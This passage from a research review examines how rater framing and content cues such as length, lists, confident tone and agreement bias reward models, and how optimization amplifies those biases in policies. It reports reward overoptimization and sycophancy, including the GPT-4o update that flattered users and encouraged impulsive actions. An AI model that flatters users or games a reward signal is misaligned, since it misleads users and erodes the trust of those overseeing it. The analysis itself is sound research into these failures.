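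The results for the learned rewards are less certain than those for the choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the curves by eye and didn't test the differences for significance. In two of the comparisons about regret, the reward apparently improved even though people's choices didn't match regret any better. The new wording or training may have helped in a way that the matching score didn't measure, but the improvement could also be due to chance.

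Asking about "better immediate outcomes" also isn't a neutral rewording of "Which path do you prefer?", because it tells people to ignore what happens next, much as HH-RLHF's separate instructions told raters to consider either helpfulness or harmlessness. The experiment therefore suggests that the content of a question can affect a learned reward. Unlike Rugg's poll, which compared "forbid" and "allow", it doesn't test two wordings with the same meaning.

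Partial return and regret also do not transfer easily to ordinary preference data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language-model training treats each response as a single decision, where the two measures largely coincide. They expect their methods to matter more for longer tasks. In a conversation of several turns, for example, one rater might reward an assistant for a quick answer, and another for asking a question that leads to a better answer later.

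### Swapping labels in preference data

Wu trained ordinary reward models on real preference data from HH-RLHF after randomly reversing 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels. The experiment did not introduce a new framing for raters. At each level, Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) five times and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion) three times, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

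Accuracy on those pairs understated how much the model changed. DeBERTa lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. But compared with a model trained on the original labels, it reversed the ranking of 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were swapped, and 20% of pairs when 30% were swapped. Some reversals made the ranking agree with the test label and others made it disagree, so their effects on accuracy largely canceled out. A few reversals would probably occur between any two training runs.

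Wu puts more weight on the margin, the average gap between chosen and rejected scores. DeBERTa's margin halved when about 16.3% of labels were swapped, and Gemma's when about 32.6% were. These swaps added to errors already in the labels. The dataset's own researchers agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time.

A model can have smaller margins and still rank responses correctly, because random label swaps shrink the margins but leave the better response ahead. With 16.3% of labels swapped, a perfect learner's margin would shrink from 3 to 1.4, or from 1 to 0.64. Gemma doesn't fit this calculation well, because randomly swapping 32.6% of labels should leave at most 35% of any margin, but Gemma kept half. Something besides the labels, perhaps the short training run, probably also affected the size of its scores.

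The models' growing reliance on length is a clearer sign of damage. The correlation between a response's length and its DeBERTa score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. With half swapped, the model still tended to rank longer responses higher (rank correlation 0.39). The labels no longer favored either response on average at that point, so the preference for length can't simply reflect what they rewarded.

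Reversing labels on close pairs also did more harm to the model's rankings than reversing labels on clear pairs. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when Wu reversed half of all the labels at random. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% with the largest margins, it changed its ranking on 23%. Wu explains the difference by proposing that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. This explanation needs more testing, because under the Bradley–Terry loss a reversed label on a clear pair should shift the scores more than one on a close pair.

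### Why random swaps are a poor substitute for framing

Unlike random swaps, a framing effect can consistently favor one kind of response. In the earlier example, the wording makes cautious responses seem 0.5 points better. This changes about 12% of the labels on evenly matched pairs, all in favor of the cautious response, and makes a cautious response that is 0.3 points worse seem 0.2 points better.

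If the same share of labels changed at random, a true gap of 1 would shrink to about 0.73, but the better response would still score higher. The number of changed labels is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

Wu recognizes this problem and argues that framing produces structured errors, which methods designed for random noise can't correct. The swaps on close pairs are meant to illustrate this, but Wu chose them only by the size of the margin, not to favor caution, confidence or any other feature that a question might make more attractive. Reversing every label in a group of pairs is also more extreme than most framing effects, which change only some people's choices.

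Wu swapped only the training labels, but a biased question would usually affect the test labels as well and could leave accuracy unchanged. Other researchers have simulated raters with a specific bias, mainly to test ways to correct for it, but they had to assume how large the bias is and which responses it favors.

### The experiment that is still missing

Two searches of recent preprints found no experiment that randomly assigns different framings to people comparing language-model responses and then compares the reward models trained on their choices. Lambert's RLHF book calls the design of rating interfaces more of an art than a science, because researchers haven't studied the effect of small changes well. The survey by Ghafouri and colleagues compared reworded prompts, but it included only 15 people and tested their ratings, not a reward model.

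One such experiment could compare asking raters which response is better with asking them which is worse. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten reward models scored single-word answers to questions about the greatest and the worst thing ever, and found that the models' sensitivity to how well a word fit depended on the question's framing. The paper suggests that always asking raters for the better response may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, which would be a problem for safety training.

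The paper didn't test this hypothesis on raters. If people were consistent, both questions would produce the same labels, since the response that isn't worse must be better. The wording could make a difference only if it led people to notice different things, such as strengths when looking for the better response and errors when looking for the worse one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets suggest this could happen, but the effect would have to show up in the labels before a reward model could learn it.

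Researchers could also vary what raters know about the purpose of their work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed that an AI system would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm. Telling raters how the developer will use their labels could therefore change those labels, even if the question and responses stayed the same.

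A convincing experiment would need at least three groups of raters, two with the same wording and one with a different wording. Comparing the two matching groups would show how much reward models differ because different people supplied the labels. Everyone would judge the same pairs of responses in random order, and the researchers would train several reward models on each group's choices. They could then use the models to score pairs that differ only in the feature the wording is likely to favor, such as caution, and check the results against labels or facts that don't depend on either wording.

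The experiment could start small. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in how often raters choose the cautious response would take about 1,600 independent labels per wording. At 50 cents a label, two wordings would cost roughly $1,600, and somewhat more if each person labeled many pairs, because those labels would not be fully independent. If the labels did shift, training the reward models would take many more of them.

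## Features of the text that sway raters and their trace in reward models

Some features of a response's text, called content cues, sway raters independently of its quality. They include length, formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user and opening words. If raters consistently favor a cue, the labels will contain an annotation artifact, a pattern that comes from how developers collected the labels rather than from response quality.

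Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that response length correlated with preference labels, and later work on length routinely cites them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied assertiveness in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They first had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in model outputs and another rate the same outputs from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals to answer did.

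The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to write more or less assertively, and collected crowdworkers' judgments of 1,500 outputs. They also checked 300 outputs themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

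Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, but a good answer may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that tone raised the ratings. The missed errors are better evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the tone and checked the facts separately, although they knew what they were testing when they checked.

### Separating a cue from quality

Thorough answers are usually longer than thin ones, and people who write them may also use headings, so counting which responses win can't separate the effects of length or headings from the effect of thoroughness. Researchers have tackled this with matched rewrites, regression and sparse features.

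In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a language model rewrites a response to exaggerate one feature, such as length, and then rewrites the result to remove that feature. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any polish the language model adds should appear in both.

In *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 marks each response for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. A regression then estimates each feature's "imprint", the number of points it adds to a reward model's score when the other features stay the same. The estimates can still be wrong if the list leaves out some aspect of quality.

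Both methods require someone to guess the cue in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They turn both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model then reads pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description of it, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

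Across seven datasets, these features captured about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. Movva and colleagues left out prompts with objectively correct answers, so their results apply to conversations where style can matter more. They also caution that the features may not cause raters' choices, but a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks for sparse features inside a reward model and sorts them by whether they rise or fall with human preference. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which can expose biases in the labels.

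### Length

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, but some of that difference presumably reflects better content.

The matched rewrites in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are meant to rule out that explanation. The models in the study, which included reward models and AI judges, favored the longer version 60.1% of the time, and their choices often conflicted with the majority vote of the three people who judged each pair. A second group of three would also have disagreed with the first on some pairs, so the conflict is not all due to the models.

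One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to change length alone. The short version states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also mentions jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels, and uses the phrase "muscular fortification" for stronger muscles. A reader could reasonably prefer the long version for its detail or dislike it for its jargon, regardless of its length.

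### Lists and bold text

In the Chatbot Arena votes, 38.8% of preferred responses contained lists, compared with 31.7% of rejected ones. For bold text, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. Longer responses have more room for both, but Movva and colleagues found that formatting still mattered after they controlled for length. In votes from the same website, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about people's values, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points.

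Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses that were identical except for one pattern, such as bold text. They made 200 pairs for each pattern by removing it from responses that contained it. FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model, scored the version with bold text higher in 95.5% of the bold-text pairs and the version with a list higher in 68.5% of the list pairs.

FsfairX's training data, a mixture of human and AI labels, leaned slightly the same way. Bold text appeared in 2.4% of chosen responses and 1.7% of rejected ones. The model's preferences matched the direction of the labels for all six patterns in the test, including emojis and exclamation marks, which were more common in rejected responses. Zephyr, a model trained with direct preference optimization, matched its labels less closely. It favored exclamation marks in 72% of pairs, although they were slightly more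 common in the rejected responses in its training data.

These win rates can make a bias look larger than it is. If two responses are otherwise identical, a reward model that adds a hundredth of a point for bold text will score the bold version higher every time. A high win rate shows that the model consistently rewards the cue, but a developer also needs to know how large a difference in quality the cue can outweigh.

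### How few biased pairs it takes

Zhang and colleagues also traced a format bias from labels to a reward model. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, and deleted those that contained the pattern they were studying. They added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the pattern and the rejected response was the same text without it. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 matched pairs per pattern. The numbers of added pairs in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages, on the assumption that these refer to the original 71,600 pairs.

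| Biased pairs added | Bold version favored | List version favored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 (0.14%) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 (0.35%) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 (0.70%) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 (1.40%) | – | 79.5% |

About a hundred biased pairs were enough to give the model a clear preference for lists. The preference for bold text grew more slowly at first, then jumped from 66% to 88% between 250 and 500 pairs. Even with no biased pairs, the model favored bold text slightly more often than chance, perhaps because of its pretraining.

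The design made the bias easy to learn. Every added pair favored the same formatting, and formatting was the only difference that could explain the label. The rest of the data contained no examples of the pattern, so nothing contradicted it. GPT-4 had labeled the original pairs and a fixed rule labeled the added ones, so no human raters took part.

People's preferences are less consistent, but they affect many more pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one response in a pair had list-style formatting, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. If nothing else differed, this would correspond to a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.64 in favor of formatting. The paper treats the labels as human choices, although the collection also includes synthetic pairs.

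Together, these results make it likely that a reward model will learn a formatting preference that is consistent across its labels. They don't show how strong the learned preference would be if it came only from ordinary raters, because none of these studies injected a bias at the strength people show.

### Confident tone

Recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for confident answers depends on the subject. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. On Reddit, giving a definitive answer without qualifications raised it by eight points. But in PRISM, whose raters often discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, asserting definitive opinions lowered it by eight points, and declining to give any opinion lowered it by 14. PRISM's raters seem to have wanted the model to engage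 with the question without taking a side.

If a reward model learns only that raters disliked uncertainty in HH-RLHF, it may penalize a response for admitting real doubt. Movva and colleagues flag this risk because raters may have wanted an answer where one was possible, rather than confidence even where it was unwarranted.

Reward models differ in how they score an affirmative tone. In Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, FsfairX scored the affirmative response higher 59.5% of the time, while ArmoRM and OffsetBias-RM did so 28.5% and 30.5% of the time. Chatbot Arena voters slightly favored an affirmative tone, which appeared in 7.3% of preferred responses and 6.5% of rejected ones.

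Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs in HH-RLHF while keeping their meaning. A reward model trained on that dataset agreed with the raters on 74% of pairs before the rewording and 71% after. Of the features they tested, only positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the model would newly disagree with the raters rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive. These effects are small, and a positive response isn't necessarily confident.

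Technical language can also make a writer sound authoritative. In Hosking and colleagues' study, ratings of complexity correlated with ratings of quality at 0.53. In the Skywork sample, when only one response used jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. On the matched pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, however, reward models and people disagreed more than half the time about jargon, and also about vague responses.

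Averaged over the paper's five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's. The difference in sign matters as much as the difference in size, because people slightly disfavored the versions with more of a feature while the model favored them.

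### Agreement with the user

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that reward models often give more weight to length or agreement with the user than to factual correctness. It attributes much of the problem to raters' cognitive biases and limited knowledge, time and resources.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested the effect of excessive agreement using 100 generated prompts that expressed an opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. When comparing responses with and without excessive agreement, people chose the more agreeable one about half the time. Reward models chose it at a similar rate, while AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

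Although the reward models and people had similar averages, they disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected if each had picked at random. The models therefore seem to have learned fairly little about when people accept flattery and when it puts them off, an error that can be hidden by an average that looks unbiased.

The agreeable responses in this test mostly endorse an opinion or praise the user. One tells the user, "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Shapira and colleagues analyzed a different problem, agreement with a factual mistake, and people may react differently when a response they like is also wrong.

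Raters' attitudes to agreement may also vary by community. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment raters preferred, by 12 percentage points, responses that framed things optimistically and left out criticism, while Reddit users preferred a critical stance. If a developer combines such datasets, how the reward model scores criticism could depend on how much data came from each.

### Opening words

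The first few words of a response can have a large effect on a reward model's preference. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* tested this by adding short statements of identity, such as "I am a woman", to the start of responses. The study trained several language models as reward models on Reddit discussions, using upvotes as preference labels, and each model took both responses in a pair as input together.

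One model, based on Llama 2 and trained on a legal advice forum, favored answers that began "I am a woman" over otherwise identical answers without that statement 98.8% of the time. It favored answers that began "I am a man" about 93% of the time in the same comparison, so much of this preference may be for any first-person opening. The model also chose "I am a woman" over "I am a man" about 90% of the time, so gender mattered too.

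This bias could also outweigh quality. The model normally agreed with Reddit users on 79% of pairs. When the researchers added "I am a woman" only to the less popular response, agreement fell by 18 percentage points. On a human resources forum, adding "I am a man" to the better response and "I am a woman" to the worse one reduced agreement to 47%, slightly below chance.

The evidence that these preferences came from the labels is indirect. Before training, the underlying language models differed in their preferences about gender and race. After training on Reddit data, they consistently favored the openings "I am a woman" and "I am black". Models trained on HH-RLHF generally preferred responses with no statement of identity. Since different language models converged after training on the same kind of data, the data probably caused much of the change.

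The paper doesn't show that Reddit users preferred comments with these exact openings. They may have rewarded comments that drew on personal experience, and the reward models may have treated any statement of identity as a sign of such experience. Movva and colleagues found that a Reddit response's win rate rose by 10 points when it offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance. That could explain the preference for a first-person opening, but not the one for a woman's opening over a man's.

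### When human labels weaken a cue

Training on human preferences doesn't always strengthen a reward model's reliance on style. Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a reward model, one trained on three earlier datasets and one trained on those plus HH-RLHF. With HH-RLHF added, the model's score bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, while the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. The two versions' scores covered similar ranges, so a change of scale doesn't explain the fall.

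The earlier version had learned to reward eloquence before training on HH-RLHF, partly from datasets meant to improve its handling of language. Labels that emphasized safety then made eloquence less useful for predicting which response raters would choose. These estimates depend on GPT-4's judgment of which responses were eloquent, and Revel and colleagues found that some such judgments changed when a different language model made them.

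GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of HH-RLHF pairs. Raters may have seen differences that GPT-4 missed. If they didn't, many of those labels must have depended on something other than helpfulness or harmlessness, possibly style.

### One-word answers to the best and the worst

The cues so far are in the response, but the question in the prompt can also change how a reward model scores words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tested ten reward models with between two billion and 27 billion parameters. The researchers asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, so they didn't have to guess which answers would be revealing. A token is a word, part of a word or another short piece of text, and each model had roughly 128,000 or 256,000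 of them. The smallest model gave some of its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope".

With this question, the models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When the researchers asked about the worst thing instead, the models distinguished more sharply among negative words. The paper likens this to framing effects in people.

The comparison is imperfect because the two descriptions in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem had the same outcomes, while "greatest" and "worst" call for different answers. A sensible person grading answers about the worst thing ever would pay more attention to the differences between "war" and "cancer" than to those between "joy" and "bliss", so some of the reversal may be appropriate.

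The models also overvalued frequent words. People similarly tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Raters could have passed on this tendency by choosing responses with familiar words. But the preference could also come from pretraining, when language models see common words far more often than rare ones. One-word answers are probably unusual in preference data, so the models may have been scoring text unlike most of what they learned from. To show that raters were responsible, researchers would need to find the same preference in the labels, for example in pairs that differ only in how common their words are.

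The ten models also differed substantially from one another, even when they had similar training, so a resemblance to human judgment in one reward model may not appear in another.

### Taste or artifact

People may simply like longer or better formatted answers. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and extra detail can save someone from having to ask a second question. If so, a reward model that favors these features has learned what it was supposed to learn.

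The evidence that reward models reflect people's taste is strongest for formatting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models' preferences differed from people's on only about 15% of matched pairs that tested structure, a much lower rate than for jargon or vagueness. But participants had instructions to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses", which may have contributed to the agreement. Without that instruction, they might have cared less about lists.

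A taste should also be reasonably stable in the same person. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment raters prefer paragraphs to lists, although most prefer lists. They also found that data from up to 16 of a person's conversations helped predict their choices in the rest, which suggests that the differences are more than random error. The improvement in prediction was small, and a stable habit could still be a shortcut, such as choosing whichever response is easier to skim.

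A better test would give raters the information they lacked. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed errors in assertive responses. If raters still preferred those responses after someone marked the false statements, the tone itself probably appealed to them. If the preference disappeared, they had been treating confidence as a sign of accuracy. To test the preference for length, researchers could ask raters to use both the longer and the shorter answer for a task and then choose again.

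Researchers can also check whether the preference changes sensibly with the request. Someone who likes numbered steps in a recipe may not want them in a message of condolence. A reward model that adds the same bonus for numbered steps in both cases has overgeneralized, even if raters do like them in recipes. Movva and colleagues give an example of topic rather than style. Community Alignment responses that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, although 75% of the raters described themselves as center or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, but a reward model might learn to penalize it even when a user asks about it.

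Sometimes a feature is common among chosen responses because the alternatives were worse. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 responses that HH-RLHF raters had chosen as more harmless than the alternative. Only 11.8% declined the harmful request for safety reasons or explained the problem with it. In 44.5%, the model had failed to answer usefully, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful, and raters had chosen them because the alternative was worse. The raters may have made the right choice each time, but a reward model could still learn to favor nonsense. Pairing the same responses with good refusals would show that raters didn't like the original responses.

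A developer may not want to train a model on raters' tastes, even genuine ones. LMArena voters tended to reject refusals and often chose toxic content instead; refusing lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on these votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test. It got 8.9% right, while guessing would have scored 25%. Many of the voters probably did want the response they chose. Whether their votes should shape the model depends on whether the developer asked them to report their own tastes, apply its safety policy or help decide that policy.

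## What happens when a policy is trained on a biased reward model

A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a policy. Suppose raters choose a confident response over an equally good hesitant one 60% of the time, and a reward model learns to add 0.4 points to every confident response. If half of a policy's responses sound confident and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of four equally good ones, the response kept will sound confident 94% of the time.

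### Picking the best of 64 responses

In practice, responses also differ in quality, which competes with the cue. Suppose quality and the cue vary independently across responses, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model computes:

reward = quality + 0.5 · cue

The reward then has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12. On average, the highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning response scores about 2.62 points above average. Quality accounts for 80% of the reward's variance and contributes 80% of that gain, or 2.10 points. The cue contributes the other 0.52 points. Each unit of the cue adds half a point to the reward, so the cue rises by 1.05.

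Best-of-64 therefore raises quality by about two standard deviations and the cue by about one. Selecting on quality alone would have raised quality by 2.34 standard deviations, so the bias removes about a tenth of the possible improvement. The change in style is easier to notice, because the typical selected response has more of the cue than 85% of ordinary responses.

The balance changes when a model's responses vary less in quality than in the cue. A model can easily turn a paragraph into a list, but its 64 attempts at a difficult question may all be about equally good. In the table, the cue's weight stays at 0.5 and its standard deviation at 1, while the spread in quality decreases.

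| Standard deviation of quality | Rise in quality | Rise in cue | Share of reward gain from cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 2.10 | 80% |

Quality rises in all three cases because it is independent of the cue, but it can fall if the two are negatively correlated. With the smallest spread in quality and a correlation of −0.8, best-of-64 still raises the cue by about 2.1 but lowers quality by 0.26. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this kind of failure, in which optimizing against an imperfect reward model makes the true results worse.

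### Training with a penalty

Best-of-n can only choose among responses the policy already writes, whereas training changes how often it writes them. As in the InstructGPT work, developers usually penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty has weight λ, the ideal result of training is:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/λ)

If a cue adds w points regardless of quality, training multiplies its odds by e^(w/λ). If 10% of the starting model's responses sound confident, the 0.4-point bonus for confidence would raise that share to 14% with λ = 1, 45% with λ = 0.2 and 86% with λ = 0.1. Real training runs only approximate this formula, and the result also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. In the example with normal distributions, training would raise quality and the cue in the same proportions as best-of-n does.

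### Formatting in trained policies

Zhang and colleagues tested whether policies pick up a formatting bias. They used the reward models described earlier, whose added bias toward bold text or lists came from artificial pairs, not human raters.

For best-of-n, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model generated up to 256 responses per prompt. Selecting among them with a reward model biased toward bold text and lists raised the share of responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest for so many candidates, possibly because Llama 3 formats its answers to any one prompt in much the same way, which leaves few differently formatted responses to choose from.

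The researchers also trained three policies from a version of Llama 3 that rarely used bold text. They trained one with a single round of direct preference optimization (DPO) on 60,000 prompts, another with three rounds of DPO on 20,000 prompts each, and a third with PPO. In each of the three rounds, the policy wrote new responses for the reward model to score. The table compares these policies with two that other teams had trained from the same starting model, using reward models trained on more preference data and no artificial pairs. The length-adjusted win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics.

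| Policy | Bold text | Lists | Win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| RLHFlow, DPO in rounds | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| OpenRLHF, PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

Three rounds of DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about a hundred. Repeated rounds can compound a bias because the policy keeps producing new responses that exploit it. Zhang and colleagues also updated the reference model each round, so the penalty for moving away from it no longer kept the policy close to the original model. After the first 20,000 prompts, the policy had about as much formatting bias as one trained on all 60,000 at once, so the extra rounds seem to have mattered more than the amount of data.

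It is harder to say how much of the change came from the artificial pairs. The RLHFlow policy used bold text even more often without them. In the separate experiments with the instruction-tuned model, even the reward model trained without artificial pairs made both formats more common, although its training data contained no formatted examples. Zhang and colleagues didn't report the natural control, which would have been training in rounds with that reward model.

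The win rates aren't enough to determine whether the policies improved as much as their formatting changed. GPT-4 also judges that test, and when GPT-4 Turbo compared responses that differed only in bolding, it favored the bold version in 80% of pairs and the plain version in 1%, and called the rest ties. Math scores changed by only a few points and fell under PPO, though the training wasn't aimed specifically at math.

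### Selecting with corrupted reward models

Wu tested best-of-n with the reward models from the label-swapping experiment. A small Gemma model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and a reference model scored the selected responses. The more training labels were swapped, the less selection improved the reference model's scores. With half the labels swapped, the best of 64 was no better than a response picked at random, yet the corrupted reward model's scores for its selections kept rising with the number of candidates.

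That rise was bound to happen, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of 32, even if the numbers are random. The lack of improvement is also unsurprising, since labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about which response is better. A developer who monitors only the reward model's scores therefore can't tell whether the responses are actually improving.

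The results with fewer swapped labels are more informative. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, random swaps shouldn't change how a perfect learner ranks responses, so best-of-n would keep choosing the same ones. The gains shrank before half the labels were wrong, presumably because the reward models had too little data or training to recover that ranking.

The reference scorer was itself a reward model, trained on the original HH-RLHF labels. If raters' framing had biased those labels, it could have given higher scores to responses that matched the bias. Wu's test therefore measures how far the selected responses departed from the raters' original preferences, and can't detect harm from biases already in those preferences.

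### Agreement with the user

Favoring agreement with the user is the best-documented rater tendency that also appears in policies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of HH-RLHF responses on 23 features. They estimated how each feature affected raters' choices with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful responses.

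Sharma and colleagues then optimized responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, which increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. Best-of-n sampling gave less truthful responses with the ordinary preference model than with the same model when the researchers added a dialogue to its input in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The preference model could evidently distinguish more truthful answers but didn't reliably score them higher without that request.

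More recent evidence suggests that the tendency among raters is weak and depends on the dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement with a user's claim. An AI grader scored how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid. Each number in the table is the percentage of chosen responses that were more agreeable than the alternative minus the percentage that were less agreeable.

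| Dataset | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable response in 59% of pairs, close to the 60% in the example about confidence. But much of this preference may be justified, because the raters favored agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. The Chatbot Arena figures are more worrying because voters there favored agreement most in the case where it was inappropriate.

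Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, preferring responses that agree with them may be justified, but a model may still learn a general link between agreement and reward. A policy could then agree with users even when they are wrong.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues show that training makes agreement more common if, among the starting model's responses to the same prompt, agreeing responses tend to have larger values of e^(reward/λ) than corrections do. When the penalty is strong and the policy changes only slightly, the condition simplifies to agreeing responses having a higher average reward than corrections.

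A bonus for agreement therefore isn't enough to make a policy agree more often. If a reward model adds 0.4 points for agreement but corrections score an average of one point higher for other reasons, light training will make agreement less common. The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees. The same small reward gap changes the rate of agreement about 25 times as much when the model agrees half the time as when it agrees 1% of the time.

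More optimization can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user and score 1. The other half are corrections, of which 95% score 0 and 5% are excellent and score 5. Corrections average 0.25, so light optimization favors agreement. With best-of-4, the share of selected responses that agree rises from 50% to 85%. With best-of-64, it falls to 20%, because the candidates usually include an excellent correction. Shapira and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the average reward doesn't determine what strong optimization will do. If the rare high scores belong to agreeing responses instead, strong optimization can increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average.

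They also tested the theory on prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges an earlier one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts and favored the corrections for the rest.

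The researchers next applied best-of-n to a different language model, which was not instructed to agree or disagree. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model had favored it and less common on the others. A policy trained with PPO also agreed with users more often than the model it started from.

The best-of-n result is good evidence that selection follows the reward model's bias, since that bias predicted behavior in a model that hadn't written the test responses. It's weaker evidence about why the reward models had that bias. The instructions to agree may also have produced a more encouraging style, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt, which asked for the assistant's favorite color and suggested blue, had no factual answer to correct.

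The link between a policy's behavior and its raters' biases also rests partly on theory. Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement in human labels, and Shapira and colleagues found it in reward models and traced it into selected responses. Neither study varied how strongly raters favored agreement and then trained a policy on their labels.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The rollout finished on April 25. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

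OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

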